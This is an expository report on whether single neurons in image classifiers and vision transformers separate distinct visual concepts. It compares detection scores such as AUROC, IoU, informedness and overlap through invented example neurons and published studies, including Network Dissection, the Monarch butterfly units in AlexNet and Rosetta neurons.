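# Whether single neurons in vision networks separate distinct visual concepts, and how the shape of their response matters

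## What it means for one neuron to separate two visual concepts

A neural network that classifies images is made of layers. The first layer takes in pixels, each later layer takes in the output of the one before, and the last layer scores every category on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". The layers in between consist of neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is one number, the neuron's activation, which is high for some images and low for others.

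For more than a decade, researchers have tried to interpret single neurons in vision networks as detectors of things such as curves or dog heads, but they disagree about how far this interpretation holds. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They came to believe that the typical neuron, or if not, some combination of neurons, responds to something people can describe in words. They acknowledge that many in the field are deeply sceptical. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and some arises because people judge the same activation by different criteria. One neuron may fire for both cats and cars, while another may have one level of activation for cats and a different level for cars. Whether either neuron "separates" cats from cars depends on which images count as one concept and what kind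 of rule one may apply to the activation.

### Neurons, channels and directions

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each channel applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image and outputs a map with one activation per position. Researchers usually treat the whole channel as a single neuron. To get one number per image, they average the map, take its highest value, or feed in a patch no larger than the area to which a single position responds.

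Vision transformers cut an image into patches. Each transformer block contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every patch separately. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) count each coordinate of the MLP's inner layer as a neuron and measure its value once per patch. Their vision models have about 40,000 to 600,000 such neurons.

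In many networks, a neuron's final step is ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. "Activation" can therefore mean the value before or after ReLU. *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of one family of neurons in InceptionV1, uses the values before ReLU because they show how close a neuron with zero output was to activating.

A direction generalises the idea of a neuron. If a layer's neurons have activations h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, a direction v assigns them weights v₁, v₂, …, vₙ. The sum v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ is the projection of the layer's activations onto v. It is one number per image, like a neuron's activation, so every definition below applies to directions too. A single neuron is the direction with weight 1 on itself and 0 on all the others. Neurons still deserve some special attention, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes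 the neurons' own axes matter to the computation in a way that an arbitrary direction does not (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

### How finely to cut a concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they allow for concepts that have no human name. *What is Missing?* (2026) defines a concept more broadly, as any family of input patterns with a common effect on a neuron. It assumes for practical purposes that the patterns also make sense together to a person, but its formal definition does not require this. Taken literally, that definition allows everything that activates a neuron to count as one concept, so the question of whether the neuron mixes concepts does not arise. For cats and cars, a narrower definition is more useful, in which a concept is a visual property that people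 can recognise across images, such as "cat face" or "striped texture".

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these share some subtle visual quality and concluded that they do not. When they synthesised images to activate the neuron strongly, a technique called feature visualisation, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no shape in common. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to tracing a network's computation, because one connection between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

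Applying that definition depends mostly on what counts as "unrelated". Suppose a neuron outputs 3 for any cat, 3 for any dog and 0 for everything else, in a collection with no other mammals. The neuron detects mammals perfectly, but if we treat each species as a separate concept, it responds to two.

A numerical score does not remove the problem. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) rates a neuron by

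r = maxⱼ h(Fⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, h(Fⱼ))),

where h(Fⱼ) is the neuron's activation when feature j alone is present at unit strength, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The neuron counts as monosemantic if r exceeds 0.999. Applied to the cat-and-dog neuron, the formula gives 3/3 = 1 if the list of features has the entry "mammal" and 3/6 = 0.5 if it has "cat" and "dog", though the neuron is the same. In a toy model the experimenter builds the features into the data and so knows the right list. For photographs somebody has to write one, and the lists differ enormously: *Learning from Emergence* (2023) cites one study with about 100 features and another with up to 100,000.

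InceptionV1 contains a real case of the same kind. Over several layers, it keeps separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which inhibit each other, and a later neuron then responds to both. Olah and colleagues call that later neuron "multifaceted" rather than polysemantic, because both views show a dog's head. But its activation may not reveal which way the dog is facing, and that information would then have to come from elsewhere in the network. So calling a neuron monosemantic doesn't establish which cases within the concept it can tell apart. That can be tested separately by choosing two sets of images in advance and comparing the neuron's activations on them. The result doesn't depend on whether the two sets share a name.

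### Three relations that may be monotonic

A relation is monotonic if an increase in one quantity always goes with an increase in the other, or always with a decrease. Three relations involving a neuron can be monotonic, and writers do not always say which one they mean.

One approach is to sort images by how strongly they activate the neuron, then measure what share of the images at each level contain the concept. In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata did roughly this for neuron 3b:379. He sampled a fixed number of images from each successive activation bin, more than 800 in total, and labelled them by hand without seeing their activations. His labels (curve, imperfect curve, unrelated, and curve of an opposing orientation) fell largely into different parts of the activation scale.

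Going the other way, from image to activation, one varies a visual property and measures the neuron's response. As a curve rotates, each curve neuron has a bell-shaped response, firing most at its preferred orientation and less on either side. Activation is thus a non-monotonic function of orientation, even though curves at the preferred orientation become more common as activation rises. Both are true because activation rises monotonically with closeness to the preferred angle, and a curve tilted slightly to the left is about as close as one tilted slightly to the right.

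The remaining relation is between activation and the network's output, and the term "monotonic features" is already used for it. In *MonoNet*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019) built networks in which increasing any unit of one chosen layer moves each output in only one direction. They made all the weights after that layer positive. Since ReLU and similar functions never decrease, increasing a unit cannot lower the units that follow, and a rescaling step at each end of this path lets the direction flip where needed. On data about adults' incomes, one unit's values were highest for never-married women and lowest for married men, and the predicted chance of a high income fell as the unit's value rose. The guarantee covers only the path from unit to output. To learn what in the input drove a unit, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compared the samples with its highest and lowest values, which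 would miss any group concentrated in the middle.

The term has no settled definition. In this report, a monotonic feature is a neuron or direction for which a concept becomes steadily more likely, or steadily less likely, as activation rises. For a non-monotonic feature, the concept is most likely in a middle range of activation or in several separate ranges.

The definition has an exact form. Let f₁(a) be the density of activation a among images that contain the concept, and f₀(a) the density among images that do not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image with activation a contains the concept are

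(overall odds of the concept) × f₁(a) / f₀(a),

so the feature is monotonic exactly when the ratio f₁/f₀ only rises or only falls. Statisticians call this likelihood ratio ordering. *Statistical inference for the two-sample problem under likelihood ratio ordering* (2022) sets it beside a looser way to express that high values of a blood marker go with disease, namely that at every threshold at least as many sick people as healthy people lie above it. A marker can meet the looser condition and still have a stretch where a higher value means a lower chance of disease.

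### A neuron with cars in the middle

In an invented example, a vision network processes equal numbers of images of background scenes, cars and cats. Before ReLU, one neuron's activations follow a normal distribution for each kind of image, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and means of 0 for background, 2 for cars and 4 for cats.

A single threshold is enough to identify cats, since about 98% of them have an activation above 3, compared with about 2% of the cars and almost none of the background scenes. Cars need both a lower and an upper limit. The range from 1 to 3 covers two standard deviations on each side of their mean, so it includes about 95% of the cars, along with about 2% of the background scenes and 2% of the cats. An image with an activation of 2 is almost certainly a car. The probability drops to about one half at 1 or 3, and falls towards zero further out. The neuron is therefore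 a monotonic feature for cats and a non-monotonic one for cars.

The usual score for a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of concept images that activate the neuron above a threshold against the share of other images that do, as the threshold moves from the top of the activation scale to the bottom. The area equals the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. A perfect detector scores 1, a perfectly reversed one scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5.

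The invented neuron has a higher activation for a random car than for a random background scene 99.8% of the time, and a higher activation than for a random cat 0.2% of the time. With background and cats in equal parts, its area under the ROC curve as a car detector is exactly 0.5. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, a tutorial for medical researchers, equates that score with a classifier "of no practical utility", yet the range rule finds 95% of the cars. As the threshold drops, it admits cats first, so the curve runs along the bottom to the halfway point, climbs almost vertically through the cars, and then runs along the top through the background. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) ties a sound use of the method to a concave curve, one that never gets steeper from left to right. It shows that concavity is equivalent to the probability of the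 event (here, that the image is a car) rising with the marker (here, activation). That condition fails for cars on this neuron, so the area under the curve is almost useless for judging whether they are separable.

Silva-Fortes, Amaral Turkman and Sousa (2012), in *Arrow plot*, describe the same problem in genetics, where a gene's expression level takes the place of the activation. When one group of tissue samples lies in the middle of the scale and the other splits between the two sides, the AUROC is near 0.5. They therefore added a second measure, the overlap coefficient, which is the area that two density curves share. It is 0 for groups that never coincide and 1 for identical ones. Using 14 normal and 20 lymphoma samples, they searched 4,026 genes and found 20 with an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6, an overlap below 0.5 and more than one peak in at least one group. The curves are rough with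 so few samples, and they call their cut-offs arbitrary, so the count of 20 is weak evidence of how common such genes are. They checked for the extra peaks separately because two groups with the same centre and very different spreads also have a low overlap.

For cars on the invented neuron, the overlap with everything else is about 0.06, which shows a separation that the AUROC misses. Other standard tools miss it too. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the samples that activated a neuron most and had it write an explanation. A second program then marked the image regions that matched the explanation with 1 and all other regions with 0, and the explanation's score was the Pearson correlation between these marks and the real activations. On the invented neuron the strongest samples would all be cats, so GPT-4o would never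 suggest "car" as an explanation, and if somebody else proposed it, it would score exactly zero. The definition of "activated" can also exclude the cars. *Learning from Emergence*, which stresses that no agreed definition exists, describes an activated neuron as one whose output lies far from its average. The invented neuron's average is 2, which is also where its responses to cars lie, so cars would not count as activating it.

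The network could use the middle range, but none of this shows that it does. Three ReLU neurons in the next layer that compute max(0, a − 1), max(0, a − 2) and max(0, a − 3), combined with weights of 1, −2 and 1, produce a bump that peaks at a = 2 and is zero outside the range from 1 to 3. A single weight on the activation cannot do that. The cars must also produce positive values before the neuron's own ReLU. If the neuron's constant is lowered by 3, the means become −3, −1 and 1, and the ReLU outputs zero for about 98% of the cars and nearly all the background. The cats still stand out, but later layers can no longer use this neuron to tell a car from an empty street.

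### Detecting a concept and telling two apart

A second invented neuron again averages 0 on background scenes, but averages 4 on both cars and cats, with the same spread. It detects "car or cat" very well, but it can't distinguish cars from cats because their two distributions coincide. No threshold, range or more elaborate rule based on its activation can beat a guess, so telling them apart would require other neurons.

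| | Cars in the middle (means 0, 2, 4) | Cars and cats together (means 0, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, cats against the other two | 0.999 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, cars against the other two | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, cats against cars | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Overlap, cars with the other two | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Overlap, cars with cats | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The neuron that cannot separate cars from cats has the higher AUROC for detecting cars, at 0.75 compared with 0.50 for the other neuron. The overlap coefficient ranks the two neurons in the opposite order.

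Both neurons respond to cars and to cats, so both are polysemantic by the definition above. We call polysemanticity overlapping when the concepts share a range of activation, and range-separated when each concept has a range largely to itself. Published definitions tend to describe the overlapping kind. *Curve Detectors* describes the usual sense of "polysemantic" as a roughly equal preference for different kinds of stimuli. Barez and colleagues require that two distinct concepts both produce large activations, and that changing those activations alters the model's behaviour with respect to both. Whether a neuron with cats at 4 and cars at 2 qualifies then depends on whether 2 counts as large.

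"Separate" can mean two things, which the table lists on different rows. A neuron can separate cars from everything else, in which case the result depends on what everything else contains, or it can separate cars from one other group, such as cats. On the neuron with cars in the middle, the relation is monotonic for each pair of groups. A higher activation points to a car rather than background, and a lower one points to a car rather than a cat. The relation for cars stops being monotonic only when background and cats form one comparison group, because the two tendencies then cancel. A good score against everything else also doesn't guarantee that the neuron separates any particular pair. On the neuron where cars and cats coincide, the AUROC for cats is 0.75 because cars make up half of the comparison images. If cars made up one in a hundred, the AUROC would be 0.995, but the neuron would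 still be unable to tell cats from cars.

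## How well single neurons detect one concept

The invented neurons had known distributions, so their scores could be calculated directly. To evaluate a neuron in a real network, a researcher first has to choose a set of labelled images, a score, and an activation threshold (or a method that doesn't need one). Researchers have made these choices very differently, and have sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the same neuron.

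### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each channel of a convolutional layer as a map of where a concept appears in an image, and compared the map with labels. They merged several datasets into Broden, which has labels for more than a thousand concepts. Objects, parts, materials and colours have labels for individual pixels, while scenes and textures have one label for the whole image.

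The procedure starts by running all the images through the network and recording the channel's activation at every position. The next step is to find the threshold T that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. Each activation map is much coarser than its image, so Bau and colleagues enlarged it to the size of the image and marked every pixel where it reached T. They then compared the marked area M with the area L that carries a concept's label:

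IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both),

with both counts summed over the dataset. IoU stands for intersection over union. It is 1 if the two areas coincide everywhere and 0 if they never touch. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. When several concepts pass, only the best one becomes the channel's label. A layer's score is the number of different concepts with at least one detector, called "unique detectors".

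The cut-off of 0.04 is low. If the marked and labelled areas are the same size, a channel passes when about 8% of each overlaps the other. But for very common concepts, the test can be impossible to pass. A colour that covers a fifth of all pixels has an IoU of at most 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, because only 0.5% of pixels are marked, even if all of them have that colour. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than any absolute count.

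Network Dissection also tested its labels with human raters. Raters saw 15 images with the most activating patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained here to recognise places, 194 of the 256 channels had a human-written description that raters accepted. For those channels, a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the Network Dissection labels. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there.

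Two choices in this procedure matter for mixed neurons. The threshold discards everything below the top 0.5% of activations, so for the invented neuron whose middle activations come from cars, the marked pixels would lie almost entirely on cats. And because each channel keeps one label, a channel that detects two unrelated things counts once, as a detector of whichever it matches better. Bau and colleagues mention such channels in passing, including one in GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) that activates on horses and dogs, and another on white ellipsoids and jets.

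### Whether the neurons' own axes are special

Looking for concepts in single neurons is worthwhile only if neurons are better candidates than other directions in the layer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used several methods of analysing units and found no distinction between individual neurons in the higher layers and random linear combinations of them. They suggested that the meaning lies in the space as a whole.

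Bau and colleagues tested this claim on the last convolutional layer of the same place-recognising AlexNet. They multiplied the activations of its 256 channels by a random rotation matrix, so that each channel of the rotated layer was a random direction in the original one. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it and compute exactly what it did before. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as neurons. With partial rotations, the number declined gradually as the angle grew.

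This is strong evidence against the 2013 claim, at least for this layer and for concepts on Broden's list. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concluded that neurons are significantly more interpretable than an arbitrary basis would be. But a fifth of the detectors remained after a complete rotation, so random directions sometimes match a concept well enough to pass. Finding a label for one neuron therefore proves little about that neuron, and the argument depends on the comparison with rotated axes.

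The rotation changes interpretability without affecting accuracy, because the rotated network classifies every image as before. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, seems to do something similar. It left accuracy about the same (50.5% compared with 50.0%) but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer to 768 channels produced many more detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts.

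Later versions of the method changed both the threshold and the source of the labels. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a version that marks the top 1% of activations and uses a separate segmentation network to label the pixels. It also included a test of whether the classifier uses a neuron, in which setting a single "snow" unit to zero lowered the accuracy for the class "ski resort" by 9–10%. An overlap score alone does not measure this effect on the network's decisions.

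### Monarch butterflies

Before Network Dissection, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) argued in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that a network trained only to classify scenes also learns to detect objects. They counted a unit as a detector for a label if raters gave that label to more than 75% of the 60 images that activated the unit most. This share, called precision, measures how consistently the unit's strongest activations match one label, but it leaves out images of the same object that activate the unit less strongly.

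Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured how units respond to those missing images. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded more than 5,000 units from its last three hidden layers. They used ImageNet's categories instead of the human labels and computed several scores for each unit to compare them.

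One measure was class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), defined as (μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀), where μ₁ is the unit's mean activation for images of a class and μ₀ is its mean for all other images. Another was informedness, which is the share of the class's images that activate the unit above a given threshold (the hit rate) minus the share of all other images that do. Its maximum over all thresholds measures how well a single threshold can separate the class from all other images.

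Unit 1199 in the layer fc6 responds to Monarch butterflies, and it shows how far the scores can diverge.

| Measure for unit fc6.1199 | Value |
|---|---|
| Precision: Monarchs among the 60 most activating images | 98% |
| CCMAS for Monarchs | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness for Monarchs | 0.82 |
| Hit rate with the threshold just below the top 60 | 5% (59 of 1,241) |
| Monarchs with an activation of exactly zero | 5.8% (72 of 1,241) |

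This unit is an excellent butterfly detector by the 75% criterion, but a threshold strict enough to give 98% precision misses 95% of the butterflies. The high CCMAS also overstates the unit's selectivity. The unit's activation is zero for nearly 600,000 of the images, so μ₀ is tiny and the ratio is close to 1 for any class that activates the unit moderately. In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

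Gale and colleagues also looked for units that respond more strongly to every image of one class than to any image outside it. They found none, although some units in small recurrent networks trained to remember lists of words are this selective. The closest was another Monarch unit, which responded more strongly to 8% of the Monarch images than to any image of something else.

For the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, the paper reports that over 99% of the images above its best threshold are not Monarch butterflies. An informedness of 0.91 means that at least 91% of the Monarchs exceed the threshold and at most 9% of the other images do. Most images above the threshold are false alarms because only one in 580 images shows a Monarch, so 9% of the rest would be about 65,000 images, against at most 1,241 Monarchs. On these figures, the share of false alarms could not exceed about 98%,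 so the published value looks slightly too high. In a collection with equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, more than nine in ten images above the same threshold would be Monarchs. The unit's AUROC for Monarchs must also be at least 0.91.

So whether the unit is a good detector depends on the task. It would be nearly useless for finding butterflies in a large mixed archive at that threshold, but rather good at telling a butterfly from one other randomly chosen photograph. Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable requires a threshold at which a unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They conclude that the hidden layers contain no object detectors.

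The hit rates may also be low because the tests assume that the unit's concept is an ImageNet category. Gale and colleagues suggest that unit 1199 responds to an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other things. If that feature were, for example, an orange and black wing pattern seen from above, it might be missing from the butterfly images with zero activation and present in some of the false alarms. None of these scores can distinguish a unit that detects a property correlated with the category well from one that detects neither well.

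The Monarch units give fairly encouraging evidence of monotonicity. On unit 1199, butterflies are a very small minority of the images above the low threshold that maximises informedness, but 98% of the top 60 images. A monotonic feature would show this pattern, although the proportion of butterflies could still dip between these two points.

Gale and colleagues then turned to networks in which Network Dissection had found bus detectors. They took the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" from each of two versions of GoogLeNet and from VGG-16, and plotted its activations for ImageNet's three kinds of bus (school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses). On average, buses activated these units more than other images did, but none of the three units reached a precision of 75%. IoU measures how well a unit marks the right pixels within an image, whereas Gale and colleagues compared whole images and treated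 each kind of bus separately. The IoU scores were therefore not enough to justify the name "bus detector", although the disagreement doesn't prove that the original labels were wrong.

### More than one filter, or more than one word

If one neuron responds to only some butterflies, others may respond to the rest. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned a weight for every filter (channel) in a layer so that the weighted sum of the activation maps picks out a given concept. Since a single filter is one such combination, the best combination does at least as well as the best single filter on the images used to fit it, and the interesting question is how many filters it needs. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) compares the method with Network Dissection and also uses a version limited to 16 filters, the number Fong and Vedaldi recommended as optimal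 for explaining objects. If 16 is the right number for a typical object, the label that Network Dissection gives to one filter describes only part of how the layer represents that object.

A single neuron can also be described by a combination of concepts. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) introduced INVERT, which searches for the description that a neuron detects best. Each description is a logical formula that joins labelled concepts with AND, OR and NOT. A beam search starts with the best single concepts, extends them one term at a time, and keeps only the top performers at each step until the formulas reach a preset length. INVERT scores the formulas by AUROC and tests for statistical significance. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates such labelling methods, notes that INVERT needs labelled images but no masks showing where each concept appears.

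Because AUROC uses the whole activation scale, INVERT needs no arbitrary cut-off at the top 0.5% or the top 60 images. A neuron gets credit for ranking Monarchs above other things even if most of them fall below the top. The rarity of the class doesn't affect the score either. This avoids the false-alarm problem described above, but it means a high score can hide many false alarms from anyone who needs to find a rare class.

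The OR operator suits neurons that mix concepts. On the second invented neuron, where cars and cats both average 4, "cat" and "car" each have an AUROC of 0.75, while "cat OR car" describes the neuron correctly and reaches 1.00. A high INVERT score shows that some formula fits the neuron, but readers have to check the formula to see whether it names one concept or two.

On the neuron whose response to cars falls in the middle, "cat" and "cat OR car" both score 0.999, because cats activate it more strongly than everything else and both groups activate it more strongly than the background. INVERT would therefore have no basis for choosing between the two formulas. It would never return "car", which scores 0.5 for the reason given in the first section.

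### Facets and unrelated concepts

InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, and each of these methods would classify it differently. If the 60 images that activate it most were split evenly between cats and cars, no label would reach the required 75%, and the neuron would count as "not a detector". Network Dissection would assign it the label with the higher IoU, if that label passed the threshold. Only INVERT could assign both labels. None of these methods could determine whether the neuron has two meanings or one meaning with two appearances, because that depends on how the concepts relate to each other.

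Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied the second possibility in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. Feature visualisation normally produces one image per neuron, which works poorly when the neuron responds to things that look different. A "bell pepper" neuron, for example, must respond to both red and green peppers, and a single optimised image may mix fragments of both. To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues took all of the roughly 1,300 training images of a class, projected their activations in a late layer of an AlexNet-like network onto a plane, and grouped them into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest its centre and started the optimisation from the resulting blurred image.

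The output neuron for "grocery store" yielded images of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. Such variants are called facets. They have little in common visually, but an output neuron's class label determines whether they count as one concept. Here they all show a grocery store, the class that training explicitly rewarded the neuron for responding to, so the neuron isn't polysemantic in the usual sense.

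Hidden neurons have no such label, so Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated each neuron most. They noticed no facets in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the facets differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers in the number and type of objects. In the fully connected layers, some visualisations seemed to merge different objects. The visualisation of one fc6 neuron looked something like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the 15 images that activated that neuron most also included whales and sharks.

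They propose "something underwater" as a description, which would make this a single concept with several facets. They consider two explanations for the merged image. Their clusters may have mixed turtles with divers before the optimisation began, or the neuron may respond to both because the network uses it to classify many kinds of images. They tried two other visualisation methods, but neither showed which explanation was right. A more direct test would separate the animals from the water. If the neuron fires for empty blue water and ignores a turtle on a beach, "underwater" is the better description. If it fires for the turtle on the beach and for a diver standing on a boat, it responds to at least two things that tend to occur in the same place.

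Nobody has found a comparable setting or shape shared by cat faces and car fronts, so 4e:55 remains a better example of polysemanticity than the underwater neuron. Distinguishing the two cases still requires a judgement about what counts as a common property.

Counting object categories doesn't make that distinction either. Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, listed the categories of the 100 images that most activated each neuron in VGG-16's convolutional layers. She scored each neuron by how evenly these images were spread over the categories, and found that single-faceted neurons became more common in deeper layers and multifaceted ones less common. However, an early neuron that detects diagonal edges will respond to fences, zebras and staircases, so its images come from many categories even though it detects one simple pattern. The trend therefore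 shows that deeper neurons follow object categories more closely, but it is only weak evidence about whether they mix unrelated concepts.

### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure mixing itself. Their index, the PSI, starts with the 50 image patches that activate a channel most. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, turns each patch into a vector, and a clustering algorithm divides the vectors into two to five groups. Three scores then describe the result:

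- S is high if patches lie close to others in their own group and far from the next group.
- Q is high if the groups line up with the dataset's class labels.
- D is high if each group has one clear name. For each group, Gupta and Kumar compare its average vector with 1,602 text prompts and take the gap between the best match and the second best. D is the average gap.

To allow for chance, they recompute each score on 20 randomised versions of the data. They subtract the random mean from the real score, divide by the random standard deviation, and map the result to a range from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The PSI is the product of the three calibrated scores, so a high PSI requires a high score on each. A neuron at chance level on all three has a PSI of 0.5³ = 0.125.

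They applied it to the last two stages of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. Values were higher in the last stage, where the median lay above the upper quartile of the stage before. They conclude that polysemanticity emerges with depth. This appears to contradict Sadeghi's trend, but both results could follow from deeper features fitting human categories better, with no change in how many unrelated concepts a neuron mixes. Deeper neurons respond to more nameable objects, which lowers Sadeghi's count of categories and raises Q and D.

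The way the index is built raises further doubts. D measures whether each group has a clear name but doesn't compare the names, so two groups that both match "dog" could score well. The random baseline for S rotates all the vectors together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged and so should leave the quality of the clusters unchanged too. Yet S alone distinguishes real neurons from the baseline with a reported AUROC of 1.000. For the full index in the last stage, the AUROC is 0.599 in the text and 0.987 in the table. The introduction's "approximately 0.99" suggests that the table is right, but even a correct 0.987 would only show that the strongest patches have some structure. This is also true of a neuron for dog faces, whose patches fall into groups by pose.

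Gupta and Kumar used the patch-swap test to try to show that the groups matter causally. For ten high-scoring neurons, they replaced the most activating patch of an image with another patch. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range. A patch from the neuron's *other* group lowered it significantly, as did a patch chosen for an unrelated neuron. They take this as evidence that the neuron is tuned to the features of a particular group. But a neuron that responds to both cats and cars should stay active when a car replaces a cat. The activation may have dropped because the patch's surroundings matter, or because the second group activates the neuron less strongly. Either way, the test doesn't confirm that both groups activate the neuron independently.

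The index also ranks neurons inconsistently. Rankings from 30 patches and from 50 correlated at only 0.41, and the D scores from two different text encoders correlated at 0.21. Gupta and Kumar recognise that relying on the strongest patches may miss mixing at moderate activation. For now the PSI is best used to pick out candidates for closer study, and its depth trend shouldn't count as a measurement of how common polysemantic neurons are.

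### Neurons that recur in larger models

Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied how the selectivity of neurons changes as models grow. They divided neurons into "Rosetta neurons," which recur in independently trained models, and the rest, a criterion that doesn't involve concepts. To find Rosetta neurons, they ran the same images through two models and computed the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other, patch by patch. A pair qualified if each neuron was the other's best match. In the vision experiments, they used 50,000 generated images to match neurons in an image generator with neurons in a model trained to represent images.

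The number of Rosetta neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A vision model with ten times as many neurons has about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total falls by half or more. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend, so the matching procedure alone doesn't explain the growth. DINOv3, a recent family of models, also showed no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because its training places extra constraints on the intermediate layers.

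GPT-5.4, a model that takes images as well as text, judged each neuron's selectivity from the 20 images that activated it most and maps of where in each image it fired. A neuron counted as monosemantic if a single visual feature explained all 20 images. The test covered five sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons at each vision model size. In three kinds of vision model, the share judged monosemantic rose with model size among the Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. Those other neurons make up a growing majority as models get larger, so a randomly chosen neuron is probably less likely to be monosemantic in a large model than in a small one.

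Their explanation treats clean representation as a scarce resource. Suppose that features are ranked by importance, with the feature at rank r having importance proportional to r^(−β) for some β above 1. Let sᵣ be the strength of the feature in the neuron that carries it best, relative to everything else mixed into that neuron. The network then maximises

Σ (importance of r) × log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN,

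where N is the number of neurons and κ a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clean feature brings less and less benefit. The solution is sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to a cut-off rank r₀, and zero beyond it. As N grows, r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β), so more features get a neuron largely to themselves, those that already had one become cleaner, and a long tail stays mixed. The observed powers of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The model assumes from the start that there are always more features than neurons. A simulation agreed with its predictions, but Dravid and colleagues had built the predicted values of sᵣ into the simulated neurons, so it mainly tested whether their matching procedure could recover them.

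One recurring neuron in a language model detected its concept far better than any neuron Gale and colleagues found in AlexNet. Dravid and colleagues used this Rosetta neuron to pick JavaScript out of a collection of code in six languages, where JavaScript makes up about 6% of the text. They took the functions with the highest average activation until they had as much text as the JavaScript portion contains. This selection had an F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, of 0.98, compared with 0.09 for a non-Rosetta neuron whose strongest examples also looked like JavaScript.

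The vision neurons have no equivalent of that test. Dravid and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's understanding of a neuron by asking it to sort ten new images into those that would activate the neuron and those that would not. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the five positive images were the next most activating ones after the original 20, and the five negatives came from the lower half of the scale, so the test included no images in between. Such a judge would very likely call the Monarch unit in AlexNet monosemantic because 98% of its top 60 images are butterflies, despite all the butterflies further down the activation scale. As Dravid and colleagues increased the number of images shown from 2 to 50, the share of neurons judged monosemantic fell in both groups, although the gap between the groups stayed about the same.

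## What the strongest and weakest images reveal about a neuron

GPT-5.4 judged whether a neuron was monosemantic using the 20 images that activated the neuron most. Most descriptions of single neurons are also based on the images that activate them most, sometimes together with those that activate them least. Researchers either find these images in a collection of photographs or synthesise them.

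### Finding extreme images and making them

To find extreme images, a researcher runs a collection through the network, ranks the images by the neuron's activation and keeps those at both ends. These are real photographs, so each one also contains whatever else was in the scene. If the top images all show dogs' faces, they also all show dogs' eyes, and the researcher can't tell from the ranking alone which of the two the neuron responds to.

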